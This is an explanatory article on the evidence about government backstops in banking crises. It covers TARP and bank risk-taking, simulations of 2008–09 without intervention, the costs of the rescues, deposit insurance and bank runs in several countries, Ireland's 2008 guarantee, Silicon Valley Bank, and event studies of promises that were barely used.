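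Researchers disagree about whether the recipients lent more. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) used records of banks' applications to compare banks the government approved with similar ones it turned down. They found no significant difference in the volume of new loans. Fortune's *Study* (2012) describes research by the economist Cole, who found that recipients cut small-business lending more than other banks did. However, Berger and Roman cite a study of 7,062 banks by Li, who found that recipients with relatively little capital expanded all major types of loans. They also cite Puddu and Walchli, who found that recipients made more small-business loans than other banks.

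Differences between the samples probably explain part of this. A later version of Duchin and Sosyura's study covers 529 publicly traded firms, which tend to be large, while Li concentrated on banks that were short of capital. As in Japan, new capital may increase lending mainly at banks that were lending less because they lacked it. *Banking Research in the Time of COVID-19* puts the number of empirical papers on the rescue at well over 100, so no single result should carry much weight.

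Duchin and Sosyura's main finding is that banks approved for help then took more risk, compared with banks that were rejected. Relative to rejected banks, their acceptance rate for mortgages that were large for the applicant's income rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the average yield on their loans rose by 23.1%, a sign of riskier borrowers. They also moved money from safe securities into risky ones. Their ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6%, so they looked safer to regulators, but their measured risk of default rose by 21.4%.

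Some of the added risk could be an intended effect of the policy, since a rescue meant to revive lending in a credit crunch should reach borrowers whom frightened banks had been refusing. Duchin and Sosyura think moral hazard is the better explanation, because banks that were approved but never took the money increased their risk about as much as banks that took it. The banks seem to have taken more risk because they learned that the government would protect them. The increase was larger at big banks and was mostly in assets that lose value when the whole economy does badly. Farhi and Tirole's model of collective moral hazard predicts much the same behaviour.

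The result is not conclusive because officials may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using banks' connections to politicians on the House finance committees, which made approval more likely but, they assumed, did not otherwise affect a bank's risk. That assumption may be wrong, because a well-connected bank might have expected protection and taken more risk whether or not it had applied.

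## Simulations of the 2008–09 US crisis without intervention

Comparisons between banks or between states miss any benefit that reached the whole country at once. To estimate that benefit, economists have to simulate the national economy without the policies. The best-known attempt is Blinder and Zandi's *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End* (2010). They repeated it in 2015 for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, with a revised model and five more years of data. The model belongs to Zandi's employer, Moody's Analytics, which also uses it for forecasting.

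### How the counterfactual works

The model is a large set of equations, most of them fitted to past US data. For example, one relates consumer spending to income and wealth, and another relates business investment to output and the cost of borrowing. Blinder and Zandi removed the policies of 2008–09 from the model, simulated the economy again from the first quarter of 2008, and compared the result with what happened. They count the difference as the effect of the policies.

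The 2015 version removes the tax rebates, the 2009 Recovery Act and the smaller stimulus laws. It also removes the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and bond purchases, the guarantee of bank debt, the public capital for banks, the stress tests and the rescue of the carmakers. It keeps the automatic stabilisers (taxes that fall and benefits that rise in a recession without any new law) and lets the Federal Reserve cut short-term interest rates to zero. The "no policy" economy therefore still gets a good deal of help. It got even more in the 2010 version, which let the Federal Reserve keep buying bonds in every run if the model's interest-rate rule gave a rate below zero.

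Removing the stimulus from the simulation was routine, because governments had used tax cuts and public spending in many earlier recessions. Most of the financial measures, however, had no precedent in the data. In 2010, Blinder and Zandi treated them as policies that narrowed credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay compared with the US Treasury. The spread on loans between banks peaked at 4.5 percentage points during the panic and had fallen to about 0.25 by mid-2010. If the policies caused the whole fall, the spread stays at 4.5 points without them. If they caused half of it, the spread still falls to about 2.4. Blinder and Zandi tried several shares because the true one couldn't be observed.

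The 2015 version models banking in more detail. Public capital and the stress tests raise banks' capital, and better-capitalised banks relax their lending standards, so firms invest more and households buy more homes. Low bank capital also raises an index of investors' fear, which pushes up the rate banks charge one another for loans and, in turn, most other interest rates. The emergency loans and guarantees are a separate term that lowers this interbank rate directly.

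### The simulated depression

| | Actual | No policy, 2010 version | No policy, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output, peak to trough | about 4% | close to 12% | close to 14% |
| Jobs lost | over 8 million | 16.6 million | more than 17 million |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 16.5% | just under 16% |
| Length of contraction | 18 months | until some time in 2011 | more than three years |
| Largest yearly federal deficit | $1.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

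In the 2015 simulation, wages and prices also fall through 2011, and in mid-2015 output is still about $800 billion a year below its actual level. The deficit doubles even though the government spends nothing on stimulus or rescues, because tax revenue falls sharply as the economy shrinks. If the model is right, not intervening would have cost the Treasury more than the intervention did. The two versions produce similar results, but they share a model and a method, so their agreement only weakly confirms those results.

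### How much of this the backstops did

The 14% figure reflects the whole policy response, much of which was ordinary fiscal stimulus rather than a backstop. Blinder and Zandi also simulated the stimulus and the financial measures separately. With the stimulus but no financial measures, output falls 6.5%, employment falls by more than 12.5 million, and unemployment peaks at nearly 12.5%. With the financial measures but no stimulus, output falls almost 6%, employment falls by almost 11 million, and unemployment peaks at almost 11%.

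Removing the financial measures deepens the fall by about 2.5 percentage points, removing the stimulus by about 2, and removing both by about 10. More than half of that 10-point effect therefore appears only when both are missing. Blinder and Zandi explain this with the tax credit for homebuyers. It raised demand for houses, which supported prices and reduced foreclosures. This spared the banks some losses and made the financial rescue more effective. Some relationships in the model also get stronger in extreme conditions. For example, a jump in the fear index has an outsized effect on interest rates and the dollar.

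Because the policies reinforce each other, the estimated effect of each depends on the order in which they are removed. Actual output in 2011 was $15,021 billion (in 2009 dollars), $2,101 billion more than the $12,920 billion simulated without any of the policies. Simulated output was $14,133 billion when only the financial measures were removed and $14,536 billion when only the stimulus was removed.

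| Removed first | Credited to financial measures | Credited to stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Financial measures | $888 billion (42%) | $1,213 billion (58%) |
| Stimulus | $1,617 billion (77%) | $484 billion (23%) |

(Whichever is removed second also picks up the effect of the carmakers' rescue, which belongs to neither.)

Both rows are correct, but they measure the effect of the financial rescue against different baselines. If Congress had passed the stimulus but nobody had rescued the financial system, output in 2011 would have been $888 billion, or about 6%, lower. If the financial rescue had been the only policy, it would have raised output by $1,617 billion compared with doing nothing. Averaging the two effects attributes 60% of the total to the financial measures, but this share is a convention for dividing the total rather than a measurement.

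The Manhattan Institute's *Breaking down the Blinder/Zandi paper (Part 2)* uses this point against the stimulus. It accepts that without the rescue of autumn 2008, finance might have stopped functioning and a contraction like that of 1929–33 could have followed. But it argues that once the rescue had ruled out a depression, the stimulus should be judged against the slow growth of 2008. That amounts to crediting the rescue first, as in the second row, which still leaves the stimulus with $484 billion. To get close to zero, the article has to add that people expecting higher taxes would have cut their spending, an effect it says such models leave out. It also has to explain why output was still shrinking at an annual rate of 5.4% in early 2009, months after the rescue began. It says the shock was still working its way through the economy and would have died out anyway.

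The financial half of the simulation covers more than backstops because it includes quantitative easing, the Federal Reserve's bond purchases to lower long-term interest rates. A narrower run removes only the public capital and the stress tests. Output then falls about 5% from peak to trough, not much more than it actually did, but by 2011 it is 4% below its actual level and bank lending to businesses has dropped to nearly half. In this model, recapitalization greatly sped up the recovery but did little to limit the initial fall.

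### A different kind of model

*The Great Escape?* (Del Negro, Eggertsson and colleagues, 2017) examines what the Federal Reserve's lending facilities contributed. It uses a DSGE model, which derives the economy's behaviour from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead, rather than mainly from fitted historical patterns. In this model, private securities suddenly become hard to sell. Firms that had counted on selling them to pay for investment cannot do so, and the economy slumps. Interest rates fall to zero and can go no lower. The government then offers to swap safe, easily sold assets for the private ones.

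Liang, McConnell and Swagel (2018), in *Evidence on Outcomes*, report the main estimate that output would have fallen about 30% more without the facilities, so an actual fall of 4% would have been a little over 5%. Del Negro and colleagues also give some numerical examples in which the facilities prevented a second Great Depression, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumptions.

A fall of about 5% without the lending facilities is compatible with Blinder and Zandi's estimate of 6.5% without any of the financial measures. The agreement gives both estimates some support because the two models work so differently, though both teams built their models knowing how the crisis had turned out. It also suggests that the backstops on their own prevented a much worse recession, but concluding that they prevented a depression requires stronger assumptions.

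*Evidence on Outcomes* is part of a Brookings–Yale project on the crisis. Its three authors worked on the government's response at the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury. They conclude that the response prevented what might have been a second Great Depression, but they warn about hindsight and about judging decisions by their outcomes. Their main benchmark is Reinhart and Rogoff's data on 63 banking crises in advanced economies since 1850, in which output per person fell by an average of 9.6% over 2.9 years and took 7.3 years to recover. In the US crisis, it fell by 5.5% over a year and a half and recovered in less than six years.

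Many of the governments in that sample also intervened, so the average does not show what happens without intervention. Comparing the US with it shows at most that the American response worked better than usual or that the American crisis was easier to deal with. To account for the second possibility, Romer and Romer measured how badly credit was disrupted in 24 countries. American disruption was as severe as any in their sample, yet the economy was doing about as well as their method predicted after two years and notably better after four. That timing fits the simulation in which bank capital mattered most for the recovery. The method may understate the benefit of intervention, because a policy that reduced the disruption would also lower the losses it predicts.

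### Are the results built into the equations?

The economist Arnold Kling, quoted by the Manhattan Institute, complained that anyone could have got the same results by running the model three years earlier. If public spending raises output in the model's equations, removing the spending must lower simulated output, whatever happened in 2009. Blinder and Zandi concede this about their stimulus estimates, but reply that other researchers have since checked the effects against actual outcomes, mostly by comparing states that received different amounts of money. Feyrer and Sacerdote found that education grants created hardly any jobs but that the rest of the stimulus created about as many as the models predict. Conley and Dupor, however, found small or negative effects on private employment.

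Those studies help with only the fiscal half of the estimate. The comparable evidence on the backstops is about individual markets. One Federal Reserve facility financed purchases of certain short-term company debts from money market funds. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Duygan-Bump and others which found that eligible debts had lower spreads than similar ineligible ones. Funds that held more of the eligible debts also had smaller withdrawals. This supports the model's assumption that the backstops narrowed spreads, but it doesn't show how much output a narrower spread saves. The best independent check on that is the rise in employment that Berger and Roman found in states where more banks received capital.

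A more serious weakness is that Blinder and Zandi's data include no American banking panic that the state left alone, so the model's 14% is an extrapolation from milder conditions. They estimated the equation for bank capital on figures from 2000 to 2014, a period with one banking crisis, in which the state intervened. None of the main financial equations uses data from before 1978. The equation for the fear index, through which much of the panic reaches the economy, accounts for only 38% of the index's past movements.

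The simulations could understate or overstate the damage from not intervening. A complete collapse of the payment system might have done more damage than equations fitted to ordinary recessions can represent. However, private investors might have bought failing banks cheaply, or the government might have acted late but effectively. Blinder and Zandi admit it is hard to imagine officials doing nothing as the crisis worsened, although they say many critics argued for that. Baker's alternative, in which the big banks fail and a clean-up follows, is less extreme and closer to the simulation that keeps the stimulus and drops the financial measures. That simulation puts output in mid-2015 about $600 billion a year below its actual level, which may overstate the loss under Baker's alternative because the simulation includes no clean-up.

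Federal Reserve staff did not predict a recession until March 2008, and they predicted an unusually severe one only after output had plunged late that year. Moody's Analytics also misjudged how deep the downturn would be. Some errors of this kind do not affect a simulation's estimate of what the policies achieved. The estimate is the difference between a run with the policies and a run without them, so an error that affects both runs equally cancels out. But forecasters in 2008 mainly underestimated how much a financial panic can damage the rest of the economy, and that error does not cancel, because the panic is worse in the run without the policies. If the model still underestimates that damage, the backstops achieved more than Blinder and Zandi claim.

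### Did policy cause the panic it ended?

Stanford economist John Taylor argues that the government made the panic worse. In his account, the worst strain in lending between banks came weeks after Lehman failed, rather than immediately. Officials were then asking Congress for $700 billion without making clear how they would use it. Conditions began to improve in mid-October, after the government explained that it would put capital into banks.

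Blinder and Zandi agree with much of Taylor's argument. They blame the inconsistent treatment of Bear Stearns and Lehman, and write that Congress made matters worse by first voting down the rescue fund. But they measure the effect of the response once the panic had started, while Taylor asks whether clearer policy could have avoided the panic, so both could be right. Taylor also doesn't argue against backstops as such, since the turning point in his account is the announcement of one.

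The simulations cannot settle the matter because they show almost no effect from the backstops before late 2008. In both versions, simulated output without the financial measures matches actual output almost exactly until the third quarter of 2008. By then the Federal Reserve had been running special lending facilities for nine months and had helped to rescue Bear Stearns. Those early measures may have bought time, and they may also have led investors to expect rescues that did not come, but the simulations capture neither effect.

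### What the rescue cost

American authorities committed $12.3 trillion, which by 2015 had an estimated final cost of $1.64 trillion, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Stimulus laws accounted for almost all of that cost. The rest came to about $156 billion, including $71 billion for closing failed banks. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) lost $28 billion on mortgage relief and $17 billion on the carmakers but made $5 billion on the financial system, for a net loss of $40 billion. Later estimates from the Congressional Budget Office put the whole program's cost nearer $30 billion.

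Deborah Lucas, an economist at MIT, puts the cost of the American bailouts at about $500 billion. Her estimate is higher partly because she counts much more than TARP. More than half of her total comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in September 2008.

The other reason is that she uses fair value, which is roughly what a private investor would have charged at the time to take on the same risk. Suppose a state guarantees $100 billion of bank debt, with a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $40 billion. The average cost is $4 billion. A private guarantor would charge more, perhaps $6 billion, because the loss would come during a depression, when money is hardest to find. If the banks survive, the government's accounts show a cost of zero, although taxpayers carried a risk worth $6 billion for someone else's benefit.

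Estimates made during the crisis are much closer to Lucas's than later ones are. In January 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to lose 26% of the money TARP had paid to banks, but the main bank capital program ended with a profit of $16 billion. In 2010 Blinder and Zandi expected Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to cost $305 billion, and five years later they put that cost at zero. The risks had been real, but the economy recovered and most of the losses never came. The later figures are right for calculating what the rescue added to the national debt, but fair value is the better measure for judging whether it was a good decision or what a similar promise would cost next time.

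In the simulation, total output from 2009 to 2012 would have been about $3 trillion lower without the financial measures, which is six times even the higher cost estimate, Lucas's $500 billion. The two figures are not quite comparable. Much of the $500 billion went from taxpayers to the creditors of financial firms, so it was not lost to the country as a whole. The $3 trillion includes the effect of quantitative easing, and it may leave out the benefit of taking over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because the takeover is not listed among the measures removed.

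Neither figure includes the cost of any future crisis that the rescue makes more likely. Blinder and Zandi find some reassurance in the price of insurance against default by the largest financial firms, which rose from an average of about 0.2% of the insured debt a year in 2004–07 to over 0.6% by 2015. To them, this suggests that investors had become less confident of another bailout. But investors had also learned how risky these firms were, and that alone could have raised the price.

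## Deposit insurance and blanket guarantees

The simulations treat guarantees as one of many policies. Deposit insurance is easier to study on its own because banks keep records of who withdrew, when, and how much of the money was insured.

### How a payout works

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and banks pay premiums into its fund. When a bank fails, its regulator closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and the FDIC tries to sell the deposits to another bank over the weekend. If it finds a buyer, customers can use their accounts on Monday. Otherwise it pays them directly, normally within days, and then sells the bank's assets.

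Suppose a depositor has $400,000 in a bank whose assets eventually bring in 80 cents for each dollar of deposits. The insurance fund pays her $250,000 almost at once, and she gets another $120,000 over the following months or years, so she loses $30,000. The fund recovers $200,000 of its payment and bears the other $50,000.

The law requires the deposit insurance fund to hold at least 1.35% of insured deposits. That is enough for a few failures at a time but far too little if many large banks fail together. The FDIC can then borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury and charge the surviving banks more later. In a systemic crisis, depositors therefore rely more on the government than on the fund.

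Many insurers pay more slowly. The Philippine deposit insurer, which raised its coverage limit to 1 million pesos in 2025, wants the law changed so that deposit records can be checked faster, according to SunStar's *PDIC pushes deposit insurance reforms* (2026). It is also asking for standing authority to announce a temporary blanket guarantee in a systemic crisis.

### The United States before and after 1934

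Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934 with a limit of $2,500, which Congress doubled that summer. About 9,000 American banks had suspended operations in the previous four years. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, and fewer than 100 failed each year until the 1980s.

The contrast exaggerates what insurance did, because the panic had ended nine months before insurance began. President Roosevelt closed every bank in March 1933, and officials let them reopen only after judging them sound. More than 5,000 stayed shut at first and over 2,000 of those never reopened, so many of the banks most likely to fail in 1934 had already closed. The public returned much of its cash to banks within weeks. The government also put capital into some 6,000 banks, and in January 1934 it cut the dollar's value in gold by 41%, which helped prices recover and made debts easier to repay.

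Insurance probably deserves more credit for what came later, when the economy shrank sharply again in 1937–38 and no nationwide run followed. But by then banks also had more capital and stricter supervision, and one country's record cannot separate these causes. As late as 2012, Iyer and Puri wrote in *Understanding Bank Runs* that there was no actual evidence of how well insurance prevents runs.

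### Who runs

Iyer and Puri looked for that evidence in the records of a small cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat. On 13 March 2001, the state's largest cooperative bank stopped paying depositors after lending recklessly to stockbrokers. The smaller bank had almost no dealings with it but still suffered a three-day run. India insured deposits up to 100,000 rupees, then about $2,500.

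The table is based on the paper's counts. For ordinary accounts, a depositor "ran" if she withdrew more than 75% of her balance in those three days. For term deposits, which carried a penalty for early withdrawal, withdrawing any part counted as running.

| | Depositors | Ran | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, insured | 10,575 | 266 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary accounts, over the limit | 116 | 41 | 35% |
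| Term deposits, insured | 4,271 | 229 | 5.4% |
| Term deposits, over the limit | 303 | 20 | 6.6% |

Among holders of ordinary accounts, depositors over the insurance limit were about 14 times as likely to run as those under it. Among holders of term deposits, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Insurance kept most depositors from running, but most of those who ran were insured. The insured depositors who ran had an average of 22,904 rupees in ordinary accounts, compared with 2,752 for those who stayed. So although only 2.5% of insured depositors ran, they held about 18% of the insured money in those accounts.

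Slow payouts in India probably explain much of this. When a bank was about to fail, the central bank froze its accounts and then decided whether to liquidate it or merge it with another. In the meantime, depositors could usually make only one withdrawal, of up to 1,000 rupees. A customer with 20,000 rupees in the bank could expect to get all of it back eventually and still have good reason to withdraw it before the freeze.

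New customers needed an introduction from an existing one, and depositors were also more likely to run if others with the same introducer already had. Customers who had borrowed from the bank were less likely to run, even if they had repaid the loan. The bank survived without help, but six months later only one in ten of the accounts that runners had emptied was back to its old balance.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that people above the limit have more money at stake than people below it. Larger balances made even insured customers more likely to run, so part of the gap in ordinary accounts may be due to balance size rather than insurance.

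Denmark offers a cleaner test because a rule change removed insurance from balances that had been covered. The government had guaranteed all bank liabilities in October 2008. Two years later it replaced the guarantee with deposit insurance capped at 750,000 kroner (€100,000), the limit the European Union had set for all its members. This left more than a fifth of deposits uninsured while Danish banks were still failing. In *The Distortive Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail*, Iyer, Jensen and colleagues (2018) used tax records to follow a tenth of the adult population.

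By the end of 2011, the portion of account balances above the limit was about 50% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the portion below. Depositors kept this money in the banking system but split it between banks, because the limit applied separately at each one. Their total deposits kept growing as before.

By this measure, the six largest banks lost only a little over 20% of their uninsured balances, even though they cut the interest they paid on large deposits relative to other banks. The others lost more than half. Depositors seem to have expected the state to rescue the big six regardless of the law. Smaller banks lent about 0.35% less for every 1% of deposits they lost. The Danish evidence shows that insurance strongly affects where people keep their money, but the change was orderly and announced more than a year ahead, so it does not show how the same people would behave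 in a panic.

### Ireland, September 2008

Ireland promised far more than deposit insurance. Anglo Irish Bank, which had lent heavily to property developers, was suffering a run. Earlier that month the government had raised its deposit insurance limit from €20,000 to €100,000, according to The Journal, but this did little for companies and other banks, which had much more at stake. According to EUobserver, European Central Bank president Jean-Claude Trichet phoned the finance minister the weekend before the decision and told him to save his banks at all costs.

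On 30 September, the government guaranteed €440 billion of liabilities at six institutions for two years, including every deposit and all but €8 billion of what the banks had borrowed from bondholders and other banks, The Irish Times reports. The total was more than twice Ireland's GDP. Most other governments that guaranteed bank debt in 2008 chose narrower schemes, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Bank Debt Guarantee Programs*. But the Irish finance department said in the state auditor's *Banking Stabilisation Measures* that some of them had made informal pledges that came close to a guarantee like Ireland's.

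The guarantee worked at first. The run on Anglo stopped, and money moved towards the guaranteed banks. Some of it came from another bank in Ireland, the British-owned Ulster Bank, which the guarantee did not cover. Ulster Bank's former chief executive told the Oireachtas (parliamentary) inquiry that it lost billions in wholesale deposits and some retail deposits within weeks.

Within two weeks, Germany had promised to protect all private savings, Denmark had issued its own guarantee, and Britain had raised its insurance limit. Iyer and colleagues explain that the European Commission proposed a common limit because it feared depositors would move their money to whichever country protected it best. A blanket guarantee in one country can thus push its neighbours into promises they would not otherwise have made.

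In October 2008 Ireland's finance minister called the guarantee "the cheapest bailout in the world so far" and planned to charge the banks €2 billion for it. The state earned €1 billion of this but lost as much through higher interest on its own debt, according to Slattery's *Banking crisis how the costs have evolved*. After the banks' property loans went bad, the state put in €64.1 billion of capital, including €34.5 billion for Anglo and Irish Nationwide, according to RTÉ's *How much did the bank bailout cost taxpayers?* (2025). By June 2025 it had recovered only €1.1 billion from those two. It ended up about €1.3 billion ahead on the three surviving banks, according to The Star's *Ireland's bank bailout era draws to a close* (2026). These figures imply a net loss of about €32 billion, or a sixth of Ireland's 2008 GDP, apparently excluding interest on what the state borrowed.

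The capital was only 15% of the guaranteed liabilities, but it was a third of a year's GDP and more than Ireland could raise on its own. By November 2010, investors were demanding such high interest that the government had to borrow from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to The Journal.

The guarantee did not cause the bad loans, and some of the €64.1 billion would probably have been needed without it. Its main cost was that taxpayers took on losses that bondholders would otherwise have shared. A narrower guarantee, covering only deposits and new borrowing, might have stopped the run for less, because someone who holds a bond due in 2012 cannot demand repayment in 2008. Irish officials chose the wider guarantee because they thought their banks were only short of cash, but at least two of the banks were insolvent.

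### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Ordinary deposit insurance was almost irrelevant at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) because more than 90% of deposits were above the limit, according to *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2023). Many belonged to technology companies that kept their payroll money there. On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress, according to Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, in Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank*.

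Depositors withdrew $42 billion from SVB on Thursday, and management expected another $100 billion to leave on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Together that would have been more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits in two days. In the 1929 panic, two Tampa banks lost deposits at about half SVB's first-day rate, which left enough time to fly in cash.

SVB could not borrow enough to stay open through Friday because it had not arranged enough collateral in advance. Barr told Congress that Federal Reserve staff worked with the bank through Thursday afternoon and evening and Friday morning to pledge as much as they could, according to Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023). The collateral still fell short, and California's regulator closed the bank during business hours on Friday.

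At first the FDIC guaranteed only the insured $250,000 per depositor. By Sunday evening the authorities had used an emergency exception in the law to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had since failed. They had less than a day to save SVB, and then a weekend, when customers could move little money, to prevent runs on other banks. If the run had started on a Monday, it would have been spreading while they decided whether to protect every depositor.

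Metrick and Schmelzing estimate that the two banks' uninsured deposits were about $228 billion, or 0.9% of GDP. By their count, the guarantee of these deposits was the second-largest in American history, after that of 2008. The FDIC initially estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks, mostly large ones.

It is harder to say what the guarantee prevented. Metrick and Schmelzing found that governments had combined account guarantees with emergency lending in 57 earlier crises, 45 of which became systemic. On 24 March they concluded that a systemic crisis was probably already under way. More banks failed that spring, but Laeven and Valencia do not count the episode as systemic, and they credit the early intervention. The earlier cases may also have been a poor guide, since most governments take both steps only once a crisis is serious.

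### How much risk insurance adds

Some of the best evidence on moral hazard comes from eight American states that insured deposits before the federal government did. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) compares insured banks in these states with uninsured ones nearby. Depositors punished uninsured banks for taking risks but paid little attention to the risks insured banks took. When crop prices rose during the First World War, insured banks drew deposits away from their rivals and increased their risk of insolvency. Prices collapsed after 1920, and by 1930 all eight schemes had failed. The schemes also had other design flaws. Each fund covered banks that depended on the same few crops, and no national government backed the fund.

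Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found in 2002 that banking crises were more likely where governments had explicit deposit insurance. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous and weaker where a country had sound legal and regulatory institutions. Countries with fragile banks may be quicker to adopt insurance, so the comparison could overstate the harm.

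Iyer and colleagues also cite a study by Lambert, Noth and Schüwer, which avoids part of that problem by studying a single country. In October 2008 Congress raised the US deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000. As the models of moral hazard predict, banks where the increase insured a larger share of deposits then took more risk than other banks, especially if they had little capital.

The case for leaving large deposits uninsured assumes that their owners will watch the bank and restrain it early. SVB's depositors instead left their money in the bank while its losses built up, then tried to withdraw it within two days. Uninsured depositors in Denmark did favour banks with more capital, but they also favoured the six banks they expected the state to save.

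### American limits since 2023

Proposals in Congress since SVB's failure have concentrated on the accounts that companies use to pay wages and suppliers. The Main Street Depositor Protection Act would originally have insured up to $20 million in such an account, as long as it paid no interest. Its sponsors cut the figure to $10 million and then cut it again, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*, and the version introduced in March 2026 would insure up to $5 million. It would also exempt banks with assets of $10 billion or less from any resulting rise in premiums for ten years, according to ICBA (2026), a lobby for small banks. In December 2025 the House Financial Services Committee (2025) had complained to the FDIC that banks' reports were not detailed enough to judge reforms like this. The bill has apparently not left committee, and the insurance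 limit is still $250,000.

Congress did make it easier to get around the limit, through a housing law that took effect on 11 July 2026 without the president's signature (Holland & Knight, *21st Century ROAD To Housing Bill Becomes Law*). The law lets small banks make more use of reciprocal deposits to compete for large customers (Williams 2026, *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*). A bank divides a large deposit into insured pieces, places them at other banks, and takes in pieces of those banks' deposits in return. A company can thus deal with one bank while insuring $5 million across 20, much as wealthy Danes spread their own deposits in 2010. The FDIC began writing the detailed rule in November (Beck 2026, *FDIC Advances Brokered Deposit Rulemaking For Banks*).

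The FDIC has also responded to SVB's shortage of ready cash, with a proposal to let banks count what they could borrow from the Federal Reserve's regular lending facility towards their liquidity. Its chair, Travis Hill, said in June that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough to meet a run (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). The proposal would encourage banks to pledge collateral before a crisis. But banks avoid this facility because borrowing from it makes them look weak, and Hill admitted that nobody has solved this stigma problem.

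The same month, the FDIC proposed cutting premiums because its fund was healthy, according to Sanneh's *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (2026). In December, Hill told Congress that the fund should not cover the failure of an uninsured bank that issues stablecoins (digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar), because such banks pay no premiums. Under a 2025 law, the FDIC would apparently handle such a failure, but the law does not specify who would pay for it, according to The Block's *FDIC chair says insurance fund should not cover uninsured stablecoin-issuing bank failures* (2026).

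## Announced backstops that were barely used

Ireland paid heavily for the banks it guaranteed. In other panics, governments and central banks made promises at least as large but spent little or nothing on them.

| Backstop | Size promised | Amount used | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury guarantee of money-market funds, September 2008 | More than $3 trillion of fund shares, with $50 billion set aside | Nothing | Withdrawals slowed sharply within days |
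| European Central Bank's Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), 2012 | No limit | Nothing | Two-year Italian and Spanish yields fell about 2 percentage points |
| Federal Reserve's corporate bond facilities, March 2020 | $300 billion, later raised | About $15 billion | Investment-grade bonds rose about 7.5% in a day |
| Bank of England's purchases of gilts (UK government bonds), September 2022 | Up to £65 billion | £19.3 billion | 30-year yields fell about 1 percentage point in a day |

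Money-market funds hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at $1 a share at any time. One large fund, Reserve Primary, held Lehman Brothers debt and could no longer pay the full dollar after Lehman failed. Investors pulled around $300 billion out of similar funds in about a week. On 19 September the Treasury promised to make up any shortfall on money already in the funds. The guarantee expired a year later, and no claims were made on it.

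In the summer of 2012, investors were demanding interest rates that Italy and Spain could not afford for long. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Over the next six weeks the ECB set out Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a programme to buy unlimited amounts of a country's short-dated bonds if the country accepted conditions, but it has never bought any bonds under the programme.

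On 23 March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before. The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September 2022, after a package of unfunded tax cuts. Gilt prices had fallen so fast that pension funds were selling gilts to meet demands for collateral, which pushed prices down further.

### How an event study measures a promise

An event study estimates an announcement's effect as the change in an asset's price from just before it to just after. Prices reflect what investors expect, so the method can measure the effect of a promised backstop even if nobody draws on it.

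*Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025) studies how bond prices responded to the Federal Reserve's corporate bond announcement of March 2020. Investment-grade bonds gained about 7.5%, or some $500 billion, over one day and about 10% over three days. The period measured has to be long enough for investors to absorb the announcement but short enough to exclude other events. Haddad and colleagues trust the one-day figure more because markets were extremely volatile and Congress was about to pass a very large relief law.

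Other news can distort estimates even when the window is short. Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016) estimated that OMT cut Italian and Spanish yields by 2 percentage points but found no change in German or French yields, so good news about the whole euro area is an unlikely explanation. An earlier version, *The financial and macroeconomic effects of the OMT announcements* (2013), also controlled for other economic and financial news released at the time, and the result held.

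An event study also misses the effect of anything investors already expected. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve bought over $1 trillion of US government bonds within three weeks, yet the announcement moved their prices very little. Haddad and colleagues think investors expected the purchases because they had seen similar ones in the previous crisis. A small reaction therefore does not show that a backstop is useless. In *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017) warn that their own estimates probably capture only part of the effect of the ECB's programmes.

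The hardest assumption to defend is that prices are a good proxy for damage. It has some support, because high yields make borrowing expensive and falling bond prices reduce banks' capital. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that share prices across the European Union rose about 13% in response to OMT, with large gains even for companies outside finance. An earlier ECB programme, under which the bank held as much as €219.5 billion of bonds, raised share prices by only about 4%. Investors apparently valued OMT's unlimited promise, even though the ECB bought nothing under it, more than the earlier programme's large purchases, which came with no stated commitment.

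### What option prices reveal

Purchases of $15 billion, about 0.2% of the market, were far too small to cause a $500 billion rise on their own. Haddad and colleagues suspected that investors were paying more because they expected much larger purchases if the crisis got worse, and used options to test this.

A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it pays only if the asset falls below that price. Suppose investors can buy two puts on a bond fund, one at $71 and one at $70. If the fund ends below $70, the first pays $1 more than the second, and if it ends above $71, neither pays. If the first put costs 10 cents more, investors are pricing in a roughly 10% chance that the fund falls to about $70 or below. The chance they expect may be lower, because they also pay extra for insurance against bad times. Repeating this comparison at many prices gives a probability for each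 outcome that investors consider possible.

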